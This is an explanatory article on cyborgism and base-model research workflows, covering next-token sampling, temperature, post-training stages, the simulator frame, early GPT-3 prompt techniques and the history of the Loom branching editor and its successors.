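# Cyborgism and research workflows built on base language models

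## What is a base model, and how does it differ from a chat assistant?

Cyborgism is a way of doing research in which a person uses a language model as a text predictor and makes every decision about the direction of the work. The person writes a passage, has the model produce several continuations, keeps the one that helps, edits it, and continues from there. People also write fiction and essays this way. *Cyborgism* (Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus, 2023) proposed the method to speed up alignment research, and pointed to Loom, an interface that stores the continuations as a tree, as the template for the tools it would need.

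Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend or, in Bereska and Gavves's wording (*Taming Simulators*, 2023), goals that follow human values or interests. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, and so brings dangerous autonomous agents closer. Kees and janus wanted more alignment research without contributing to capabilities research, so they chose base models, which most people have never used.

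ChatGPT and its competitors are chat models, in which an assistant replies to a user's requests. Each began as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers then turned it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Kees and janus mostly reserve the name "GPT" for models without post-training. This has since become confusing, because the GPT models most people use have had a lot of it.

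### Predicting, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains to readers from psychology how this works. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every position in the text. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model computes its prediction from the last layer's state at the last position.

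Training repeats this over an enormous amount of existing text. At each position, the training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. Over many passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If half of all passages that begin alike continue with the same word, a model that gives that word a probability of 0.5 has a lower average penalty than one that gives it 0.9 or 0.1.

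Nothing in this penalty rewards truth or helpfulness. Where people commonly make a certain mistake, the mistake is the correct prediction.

Before anyone began turning it into an assistant, the smaller base model in the open Olmo 3 family was pretrained on six trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). It was then trained on another 100 billion tokens from a second mixture of texts, and a further stage increased the length of text it can process at once to about 65,000 tokens.

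To generate text from a model's probabilities, the software picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again on the longer passage. This process is called sampling, and a completion is one sampled continuation of a given text. Each sampled token affects the predictions that follow, so two completions of the same opening can diverge at the third word and end up in different genres.

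Users can tilt the draw with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and divides by the total so that the results again add up to one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a passage ends "The ferry leaves at" and the only possible continuations are "noon", "dawn" and "six", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 (they add up to slightly more than one because of rounding). At temperature 2 the exponent is one half, which makes the probabilities more even.

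| Continuation | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| dawn | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| six | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%. Small changes to these probabilities compound over a longer text. If every step offered these same odds, the chance of drawing the most likely token ten times in a row would be about 1 in 1,000 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 66 at temperature 0.5. Low temperatures therefore keep a text predictable, while high temperatures push it towards less likely tokens and eventually nonsense.

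### The same request, put to each kind of model

Chat models generate text by this same loop of prediction and sampling, but the text they produce is different. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 that was among the first widely used post-trained models. The announcement shows how both models responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four more requests, asking for explanations of the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT explained that people went to the moon and took pictures.

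GPT-3's output looks stupid as a reply, but it is quite a reasonable prediction, since a line like that could easily come from a teacher's list of exercises, where the next item would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model is guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page.

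*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives more examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. When asked what a certain list was for in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options, as in an exam. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior, but they did not select among the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, and that InstructGPT's own answer was not quite right. So a base model sometimes answers a question and sometimes doesn't, depending on which kind of document it happens to produce when its text is sampled.

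Even large base models continue the text past the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed it with George W. Bush, then added that the governor of Florida that year was Jeb Bush, followed by news items about executive orders and internet gambling and an encyclopedia entry on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, gave only the president's name and dates in office before stopping.

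To get an answer from a base model, a person has to supply a document in which an answer plausibly comes next. A page of questions, each followed by a correct answer, often works if the real question is at the bottom. The opening of an interview with an expert often works too. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could perform many of the tasks they gave InstructGPT but needed this more careful prompting. Chat software does something similar out of the user's view. It wraps each message in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and post-training has made an answer the likely continuation after those markers.

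### What each stage of post-training does

Ouyang and colleagues used a three-step process that most later recipes build on. In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning, they hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to sample requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies, using about 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, with the same kind of penalty, but on examples of an assistant doing as it is asked instead of general internet text.

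In the second step, the contractors ranked several replies to the same request from best to worst. The team then used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a number estimating how much the contractors would like the reply.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Lambert notes that fine-tuning corrects the model one token at a time, whereas this method scores a whole reply and can also push the model away from bad ones. The model's probabilities, which the earlier penalty tied to the frequencies in human writing, now also reflect what a group of raters preferred.

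It matters who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues describe theirs as mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Many developers have since replaced the reward model with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of replies, one better and one worse. Many also add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a current sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The same developers also trained versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore choose which stages to use, and "post-trained" covers models with rather different training histories.

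Post-training takes far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that their two main post-training runs used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second, sustained for a day), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI inferred that so little training could not teach the model much that was new, and suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. A stronger version of this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and post-training mainly teaches format and style.

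The hypothesis seems to be roughly right about what models know, but to understate how much a change in the way they use that knowledge can affect the answers people read. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether they could tell if a German text was written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could tell the two apart from the models' internal states, but the models used this information poorly in their own answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training instead corrected poor answers from several base models.

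### Simulators and simulacra

Before base models existed, writers on advanced AI sorted the systems they imagined into a few types, which Kees and janus illustrate with global warming. An agent has a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, and pursues it without further instruction. A genie carries out an order, such as writing and sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next one. An oracle answers a question, such as how best to stop global warming, and then waits for another.

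A base model continues the text it is given and does not necessarily answer questions as an oracle would. Given a question, it may continue with the rest of a magazine article, a list of discussion topics for schools, or a comment thread in which everybody is wrong. According to *Cyborgism*, the best possible answer is only a small fraction of the ways a document that opens with a question could continue.

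In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, janus proposed a separate category called the simulator, a model that extends a text by sampling likely continuations and has no goal of its own. A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the text. janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a person taking an exam but are not what the exam tests. A simulacrum may have goals that the simulator does not share. For example, a villain in a generated story has plans, but the model will continue the story as readily with his defeat as with his triumph.

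Simulacra need not be characters. Bereska and Gavves contrast a generated description of a forest and stream, which has no aims, with a generated speech urging an audience to recycle, which reads like someone trying to persuade. They also restate janus's principle that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill. For example, a model that is good at predicting bad chess players will play bad chess.

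A foolish answer from a base model primarily reflects the simulacrum that the prompt called up, and a different prompt may call up a better-informed one. A single failure is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do, and even after a success, the next sample may be worse.

Chat models are harder to classify as simulators or agents. One view is that post-training leaves the simulator unchanged but makes one simulacrum, the helpful assistant, overwhelmingly likely to appear. Bereska and Gavves instead say that reinforcement learning creates an agent on top of the base model, and Kees and janus hold that such training gradually makes the system itself more goal-directed. The two accounts imply different expectations about how far a prompt could restore the base model's range of characters.

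The simulator frame is a way of describing models, and no test measures how much of a simulator a given network is. In its modest form, it is little more than the claim that repeated sampling from a good predictor produces text that unfolds as real text does, which is hard to dispute. Bereska and Gavves make a much bolder claim, which they call the simulator hypothesis, that a model optimized strongly enough for text prediction will simulate the processes that caused the text, including human thought. They do not say how strong the optimization must be, and a network might predict a conversation very well through a shortcut that does not resemble human thinking. Writers have since revised the frame, but the 2023 proposal relies on it as janus first stated it. The proposal needs only the modest form to explain why a person steering a base model has to think about what kind of document is on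 the screen.

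## How did people learn to work with GPT-3 before chat assistants?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, but only invited users could send text to it directly through its API, an interface for programs. Everyone else could use it through Nick Walton's game AI Dungeon, in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. AI Dungeon 2, released in December 2019, ran on GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. In July 2020 Walton announced a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3 (Mind Matters, 2020). Janelle Shane, an AI researcher, had played the GPT-2 version as a goose, and that month she tried it again with GPT-3. She told Publishers Weekly that the difference in coherence was "striking" (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020).

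Walton's team had trained Dragon further on AI Dungeon's own data, so it was not quite the base model. Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher who had API access from June 2020, warned people not to judge GPT-3 by Dragon. He reported that GPT-2 wrote the first reply in any custom game, which stopped players from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. He also described how two critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had used AI Dungeon to collect questions that GPT-3 supposedly could not answer. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the same questions to GPT-3 itself, it got half of them right.

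Branwen's collection of poems, parodies and dialogues, *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*, was online by 15 July 2020, when a MetaFilter thread, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), linked to it. He judged a model by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. He had read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems for each one he kept, but only about five, sometimes three, with GPT-3 and a good prompt. These are one person's estimates and depend on his taste, but a drop that large would let someone find many more good poems in an evening.

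The collection also contained advice, which influenced later users more than the poems did. People usually had to train GPT-2 on examples of a particular kind of text to get more of it. GPT-3 would often produce it from a suitable opening, so Branwen proposed treating the prompt as a program written in ordinary language. He suggested imagining that a person had already written the desired text, and then typing its first few sentences. When he asked for literary parodies, for instance, GPT-3 would begin one and then drift into one-line reviews of famous novels. He fixed this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody himself.

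He also insisted that a bad sample proves only that the prompt failed. Arram Sabeti made the same point in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), for which he ran four slightly different story prompts five times each. The principle is sound, but it makes it very hard to show that a model *can't* do something, since someone can always propose another prompt.

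### Prompts as openings of documents

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, turned this folklore into a theory and tested it on a small scale. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 with zero-shot prompts, which only describe a task, and few-shot prompts, which also include several solved examples. GPT-3 did better with more examples, and many readers concluded that it was learning the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell thought the examples mostly served to identify the task, a function they called task location. Nobody can learn French from ten sentence pairs, so a model that translates after reading ten pairs must have learned French in pretraining.

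A prompt can fail at this when it fits several kinds of document, as the moon-landing request did. If *d* stands for a kind of document, the chance that an answer comes next is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_d P(d \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, d)$$

A network need not carry out this sum internally, but it is a useful way to think about writing prompts. Suppose someone wants to know why bakers rest bread dough, and types an instruction:

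> Explain why bakers rest bread dough before shaping it.

This could come from an exercise sheet, a forum thread or a reference page. Say their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that an answer comes next in 5%, 40% and 90% of such documents. The chance of an answer is then 0.025 + 0.12 + 0.18, or about a third. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The same request can instead be the opening of a manual:

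> Chapter 4: Resting and shaping
>
> Bakers rest bread dough for about twenty minutes before they shape it. They do this mainly because

The chapter heading makes the text unlikely to be an exercise sheet or a forum thread, and the word "because" needs a reason after it. If the text is now 97% likely to be a baking manual, and a manual would continue with a reason 98% of the time, the chance of an answer is about 95%. GPT-3 would probably write that resting relaxes the gluten. But the frame only makes a reason likely, not necessarily a correct one. A bad baking manual would also give a reason, and if the user had written "twenty hours" by mistake, the model would quite likely have explained that too.

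Reynolds and McDonell give a similar sequence for translation. After "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, GPT-3 often writes another French sentence. Putting a line break after the French sentence, or quotation marks around it, makes a translation more likely. The best format is one that leaves hardly any other reasonable continuation, such as a line labelled "French:" followed by one labelled "English:".

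Characters and situations can also replace a long list of instructions. If a prompt asks the model to be thorough, explain simply and point out mistakes, the model may write a comic dialogue in which one speaker finds fault with everything and grows increasingly exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies the right behavior. Naming an expert is less dependable. In one of the paper's examples, a fictional machine called the Expert Generator summons the person best qualified to say how humanity should align advanced AI. GPT-3's continuation named Elon Musk, and the narrator then remarked that he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

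Reynolds and McDonell tested whether prompts needed examples by having two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, translate French into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. The "master translator" prompt in the last row introduces the English version as the flawless work of a masterful French translator.

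| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" / "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" / "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" / "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the two labels without any examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples, and adding ten examples to the labels raised the score by a tenth of a point. This is the paper's best evidence for task location. Adding a single example made the labelled prompt worse on both models. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that GPT-3 had treated the example as the earlier part of a story and carried its content into the translation.

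The evidence for this theory is limited. On Babbage, the labels alone scored below OpenAI's format with ten examples. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3 for models of roughly these sizes, are higher than any in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of API limits. Their rerun of OpenAI's one-example prompt also scored 24.1 on Curie, where OpenAI had reported 31.4, so something else differed between the two setups. They noticed that many zero-shot failures contained no attempt at translation and predicted that leaving these out would close most of the gap with 64 examples, but they did not test this. The results show that OpenAI's zero-shot scores understated what these models could do on one task, but leave open how much models learn from examples on tasks less familiar than translation.

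### Who discovered step-by-step prompting?

The best-known technique from this period is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that must answer in its first token has only one pass through its layers to reach the answer, while writing intermediate results first lets it use them in later passes. Reynolds and McDonell point out that the order also matters, because reasoning written after an answer can only justify it.

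*NN Inner Monologue*, a page on Branwen's website, uses simple arithmetic to show how errors compound across steps. If a model gets each step of a problem right with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the rest, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. For five steps, that is about 59% at *p* = 0.9 and 95% at *p* = 0.99. Splitting a problem into easier steps can therefore help a great deal, but it helps little if the model often gets those steps wrong.

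In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus claims to have written about the technique later called chain-of-thought prompting in 2020, two years before most people recognized it, and says that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about it early on. *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits users of the API and AI Dungeon, who had a fictional character work through arithmetic in conversation with the player. Both accounts were written later, so posts from the time are better evidence.

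Reynolds and McDonell cite two 2020 posts by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid, who used AI Dungeon dialogues to make GPT-3 break problems into steps and check candidate answers one by one. They also cite Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). Robertson asked GPT-3, through AI Dungeon, how to add up a list of numbers in two repeated steps. He then used two separate sessions, one to pick out the first item on the list and the other to keep a running total. This worked on a short list after he twice regenerated an output that was not an answer, but the model struggled with large sums.

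Robertson did much of the thinking himself, correcting mistakes within the dialogue and deciding what each session should do. One commenter predicted that the examples people shared most would be those where it was hardest to see how much work the human was doing. Another pasted in Robertson's opening question, got a muddled reply about a function called "recursive_sum()", and asked what he was doing wrong. Robertson advised him to keep going and teach the model. If Branwen was right that GPT-2 wrote the first reply in custom games, the muddled reply may not have come from GPT-3.

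By February 2021 the technique no longer needed a human guide. Reynolds and McDonell proposed adding a fixed sentence, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", to any question. A 2022 paper became famous for nearly the same sentence. In their own mathematical example, Reynolds and McDonell asked GPT-3 for *f*(*f*(3)), where *f*(*x*) = *x* × *x*. It correctly worked out that *f*(3) is 9, but then gave the answer as 27 instead of 81. They did not measure whether the sentence improved accuracy across many problems.

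So janus's broader claim holds up, because GPT-3 users were prompting it to work in steps in 2020, and a general-purpose version of the technique was in print eleven months before the January 2022 paper that introduced the name "chain-of-thought". The only evidence that janus personally wrote about it in 2020 is janus's own account. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces the academic work through "scratchpad" research in 2021 back to a 2017 paper on explanations. The 2022 researchers added measurements, showing that examples with written-out reasoning raised a 540-billion-parameter model's success rate on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. By 2023 developers were routinely training models on such reasoning, so a trick that players had found in a game also mattered to capabilities research.

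Fiction was a sensible place to discover step-by-step prompting. People rarely show every step when they write, so a model trained to predict their text tends to jump to the answer. When a story has a character working through a problem aloud, the natural continuation includes the steps.

### From the retry button to Loom

janus came to GPT-3 through AI Dungeon as well, in the summer of 2020, and was soon spending hours a day on it. The appendix describes how the standard game, with the AI as dungeon master and the player taking turns, quickly gave way to something else. janus let the model write at length and stepped in only to make small edits, cut a passage short or have it written again. For the first month or two the results were chaotic. Historical simulations slid into science fiction and psychological horror, and what coherence they kept came partly from janus rejecting the completions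 that lost it.

The retry button was essential because the first completion was usually far worse than the best of several. But each retry took about 15 seconds, and often more than one completion was worth continuing, while AI Dungeon had no way to keep more than one. janus saved the alternatives in Google documents linked to one another, then copied them into a tree in a diagramming app when there were too many documents. To return to an earlier branch, janus had to reassemble its text from several places.

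janus then built a web app that controlled many AI Dungeon games at once through an automated browser. It showed up to a dozen completions of the same text side by side and let janus edit the whole text as one document. Around this time the writing improved so sharply that janus was at times almost convinced that AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model.

janus concluded that it had not, and put the change down to choosing among many completions and feeding the good ones back in. That is plausible, since each good passage makes more good writing a likelier continuation. It is also hard to verify. Branwen complained that AI Dungeon kept changing behind the scenes, sometimes with drastic effects on quality, and by then janus also had months of practice. Nobody compared the old and new interfaces on the same model.

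The name came from one of these sessions. In the middle of a fight scene, a character began to explain how a "Loom of Time" wove possible futures into a single history. janus steered another character into asking about it, and one of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for the device, including its interface. After getting API access to GPT-3, janus built a working version that saved every branch automatically. The intensive use lasted only about six months. In 2023, janus wrote that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much with alignment research directly, and valued the experience mainly for what it had taught about how such models behave.

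## How does Loom work?

Loom is a text editor built for generating completions, choosing one and editing it. It shows the completions side by side and saves them all in a tree. After choosing one, the user can branch from its end, from a word in the middle, or from an earlier sentence, and Loom generates a new set of completions from there. If the chosen branch turns out badly, the user can return to a completion they rejected.

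### Nodes and paths

Loom stores text in nodes. Loom's *glossary / ontology* defines a node as a container for a segment of text, and its children as segments that directly continue it. Several completions of the same text are therefore siblings. The root is the opening from which everything else branches.

To show one version of the text, Loom joins the segments on the path from the root to a node the user chooses. When the user asks for more, Loom sends the joined text to the model as the prompt and attaches the completions as children of that node. It sends nothing from other branches, so a rejected idea has no effect on what the model writes next. In an ordinary chat, a bad answer stays in the conversation and can influence later answers. If the user branches from the middle of a node, Loom splits the node in two and attaches the new completions to the first part.

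The version the glossary describes sends the model only the last 6,000 characters of the path, or roughly 1,000 English words, because early models could process only a limited amount of text at once. The screen still shows the whole path, so in a long story the user can see early events that are missing from the model's input. The user can supply missing details through per-node memory, which is hidden text attached to a node. This memory can differ between nodes, so one branch can include a note that the butler is dead and another a note that he escaped.

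The open-source version, socketteer's *loom*, has two main views. The read view shows one path as continuous prose, and the tree view shows the nodes as a diagram in which the user can collapse branches, move them to a different parent or merge them. Bookmarks mark places to return to, and chapters divide a large tree into named parts. The user can also save an edit as a new sibling node, keeping the original, or replace a single word with one of the model's likely alternatives at that point.

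### A session with three branch points

Suppose an alignment researcher notices that a reward model gives long answers higher scores than short ones, and wants to know why. A bare question might lead a base model to produce more questions, so the researcher writes the opening of a lab notebook. (All the text in this example is invented.)

> 14 March. The reward model scores long answers higher than short ones. Either our raters prefer length, or the reward model has exaggerated a mild preference of theirs. To find out which, we could

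Loom generates five completions. Three contain proposals: interviewing the raters, retraining the reward model on answers of equal length, and padding good answers with repetition to see whether their scores rise. The fourth turns into an advertisement for annotation software, and the fifth restates the problem. The researcher keeps the completion about padding but deletes its last sentence, which claims that the test has already worked.

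Before generating again, the researcher types "The trouble with this test is that". Without those words, a base model would probably describe the test approvingly, but now it is likely to produce an objection. In one completion, the objection is that padding might make an answer confusing, so its score could fall for reasons unrelated to length. In another, it is that a higher score would be evidence about the reward model but not about the raters. The second objection is more serious because it means the test cannot answer the question in the opening. The researcher continues from it and bookmarks the first for later.

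The chosen completion goes on to recommend dropping the test altogether. The researcher disagrees, so the third branch point is in the middle of the node, just after the word "raters". The researcher types "unless" and generates five more completions. One cites a study by two psychologists. Sampling does nothing to check whether such a study exists, so the researcher would have to look it up before relying on it. Another completion is much simpler, and the notes now read as follows, with the model's words in bold:

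> 14 March. The reward model scores long answers higher than short ones. Either our raters prefer length, or the reward model has exaggerated a mild preference of theirs. To find out which, we could **pad good answers with repetition and see whether their scores rise.** The trouble with this test is that **a higher score would show what the reward model likes and nothing about the raters,** unless **they score the padded answers too.**

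This is a workable experiment. If padding raises the reward model's scores but not the raters' scores, the reward model overvalues padding. The model generated the test and the objection, and the researcher decided which objection mattered and kept the test.

Research notes need closer supervision than stories. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 guide to working this way, distinguishes domains that tolerate drift from domains that don't. If a character in a story suddenly has a sister, the story can continue with her in it. But a false claim in a scientific paper makes the text resemble a bad paper, and the model may then continue it as one. GPT-3 did not distinguish between the user's words and its own, so any error the user left in the text influenced what it generated next.

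### Why users prune

A tree grows far faster than anyone can read. With *N* completions at every node and *L* levels, the number of generated nodes is

$$N + N^2 + \dots + N^L = \frac{N(N^L-1)}{N-1}$$

Generating five completions from every node for four levels produces 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 nodes. If the user continues only one completion from each set, the total is 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 nodes. The finished text is the same length in both cases.

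| Completions continued from each set of five | Nodes after four levels | Words to read, at 100 per node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 75 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 780 | 78,000 |

Continuing even two completions from each set nearly quadruples the reading, and continuing all of them produces a novel's worth of text to get a 400-word passage. So users mostly follow one branch and go back if they don't like the result.

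Pruning also lets a user steer the model without writing anything. A user who picks the gloomiest of five openings will tend to get gloomy continuations. janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling". Each choice can add more information when there are more completions to choose from.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* describes using five to ten completions near the start of a tree and fewer than three after a few levels. Variety is most valuable early because the first choices determine what kind of text it will be. The paper also describes raising the number of completions or the temperature when a promising branch became dull. It recommends temperatures between 0.5 and slightly above 1, and reports that most output above 1.5 is gibberish.

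Using fewer, longer completions takes less computation, because the model processes the whole prompt again for each request. If a user extends a 500-word opening by 1,000 words in ten equal steps, the model processes 9,500 words of prompt in total, compared with 500 for a single completion. However, a single completion gives the user only one chance to choose how the text continues.

janus has described generating anything from under five to over 100 completions at a step, with branch points usually no more than a paragraph apart. At the upper end this is laborious. A hundred completions of 50 words each come to 5,000 words of reading for one short paragraph. By janus's account the largest of these trees reached about 10,000 pages, most of which must be alternatives that no reader of a finished text would ever see.

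janus did not regard those alternatives as waste. *language ex machina* is an essay that janus produced in Loom with the base model code-davinci-002, choosing among its completions and making small edits. janus credits the branches generated along the way with helping to form many of the ideas behind the simulator frame. That is a plausible benefit of reading a great many continuations of one's own argument, although janus is the only witness to it.

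### What the block multiverse shows

A few samples give a poor picture of which continuations are likely under a model. A word with a 20% chance of coming next will be absent from a set of five completions about a third of the time, and the user may conclude that the model would never produce it.

Loom's "block multiverse" view shows every possible next token as a block whose height is the token's probability. Each block divides into smaller blocks for the tokens that could follow it, so the view shows many short continuations at once. A later block's height is the product of the probabilities of the tokens on the path to it, including its own. If the first token has a probability of 0.4 and the second has a probability of 0.5 after it, the second token's block has a height of 0.2.

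Blocks soon become too thin to read, so the user can click on one to enlarge it to fill the view. This has the same effect as assuming the text went that way and recalculating the probabilities of what follows. The user can then extend the plot from there. The user can also type in the continuation that a person wrote, and Loom colors its blocks black. A thicker black band means the model gave the writer's words a higher probability.

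*First Cloth*, a record of a June 2026 session with the base version of GPT-4, gives the sort of numbers that such a plot contains. The session used coloom, a newer tool of the same kind that saves the likely alternatives to each token along with the tree. Two branches grew from one prompt. These were the probabilities of the first token, converted from the logarithms in the record:

| First token | Logarithm of the probability | Probability |
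|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15% |
| and | −2.39 | 9% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 6% |
| the | −3.35 | 4% |
| their | −3.58 | 3% |
| as | −3.78 | 2% |

The branch that began with "working" became a romance. The one that began with "as" was about a boy, an old woman who grows distant, and a loom that turns into a computer. The probabilities also show that the model did not strongly favor any opening. The five most likely first tokens account for only 36% of the total, so at temperature 1, nearly two thirds of further completions would begin with a token outside those five.

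The probability plot helps users choose branch points. More samples are likely to bring something new when the probability is spread over hundreds of tokens. If one token has 99%, nearly all of another hundred completions would begin the same way, so it is better to branch elsewhere or change the text. However, the plot only shows the probabilities of words, and different words can lead to the same idea. "Working" and "weaving" might both have opened the romance, for example, but someone would have to generate the longer text and read it to find out.

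### The idea behind Loom

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described an early version of the interface and the idea behind it in *Multiversal views on language models*. A single sampled text follows only one of the model's possible continuations at each step. A user who keeps several samples and continues each of them creates a branching structure, which Reynolds and McDonell call a multiverse. They compare it to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch.

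Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two ways branches can differ. Suppose a story opens with a stranger handing a child a key. The child may take it in one branch and run away in another, which they call a dynamic difference because different events follow. The text also leaves open who the stranger is, so the stranger may turn out to be a kidnapper in one branch and a grandfather in another. They call this an interpretational difference. By reading several continuations, writers can find ambiguities they had missed in their own text. The same applies to a research memo, where a vague term may lead to incompatible arguments on different branches.

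According to the paper, readers and writers already imagine alternatives this way. For example, a reader wonders whether a mentor character is good or evil, and the writer plays on that doubt. A branching interface would let writers see possibilities they would otherwise have to hold in their heads.

Loom can be understood without the comparison to physics, because it relies only on the fact that repeated sampling gives different results. Any process with repeated random choices forms a tree, including a chess game with randomly chosen moves. A language model's unsampled branches do not exist until somebody computes them. *The Compleat Cybornaut* defends comparisons to physics only as aids to intuition.

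The paper's design advice has aged better. Branching at fixed intervals is wasteful, because sometimes there is only one sensible next word. Reynolds and McDonell instead propose adaptive branching, in which the software draws different tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, one token is enough wherever the model gives that token a 99% probability. At the fork in *First Cloth*, the five most likely tokens together would not reach 50%, so the tree would split into at least six branches.

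Reynolds and McDonell also found that when generating text was easy but rearranging it was hard, users could become passive, relying almost entirely on the model's output and playing along as if in a text adventure. To encourage more human writing, they were adding better editing tools and floating notes, which hold passages outside the tree. Their prototype also let separate branches lead into the same node, so a writer could make two timelines converge, which the model never does by itself. In the version that Loom's glossary describes, each node can have only one parent.

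There is little evidence that Loom helps people write. Five beta users wrote stories equivalent to thousands of pages, and three of them reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that the early results "leave no doubt" about the power of language models as writing assistants. But they did not have independent readers judge the stories, or compare the tree with an ordinary editor connected to GPT-3. Five enthusiasts with early access to GPT-3 might well have been delighted by either interface. Reynolds and McDonell also observe that flaws in the interface could easily damage users' feeling that the work was theirs.

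### Later versions of Loom

The original Loom was hard to install and learn. Its successors mostly keep the tree and change where it runs or how many of the model's probabilities the user can see.

The Obsidian plugin adds Loom to a popular note-taking program. According to its description, *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, the user presses a key combination anywhere in a note, and the plugin generates a set number of completions from the text before the cursor. A sidebar shows the tree and settings, and another pane shows the full text of the current node and its siblings. Researchers who already keep their notes in Obsidian don't have to move text between programs.

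Exoloom runs in a web browser, so a new user can try branching without setting up a Python program. Logitloom comes closer to the block multiverse by building its tree out of the model's most likely tokens, to a width and depth that the user sets. This makes it better suited to examining a model's tendencies than to drafting an essay. Tapestry Loom is for people who spend a lot of time with base models, and draws on the designs of all these earlier tools. Pantheon, which came from people working on cyborgism, instead has simulated characters comment on a user's notes.

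I don't expect the choice of tree-based tool to affect a writer's results much, since all of these tools use the same basic cycle of generating, selecting and editing.

### Branching over decisions

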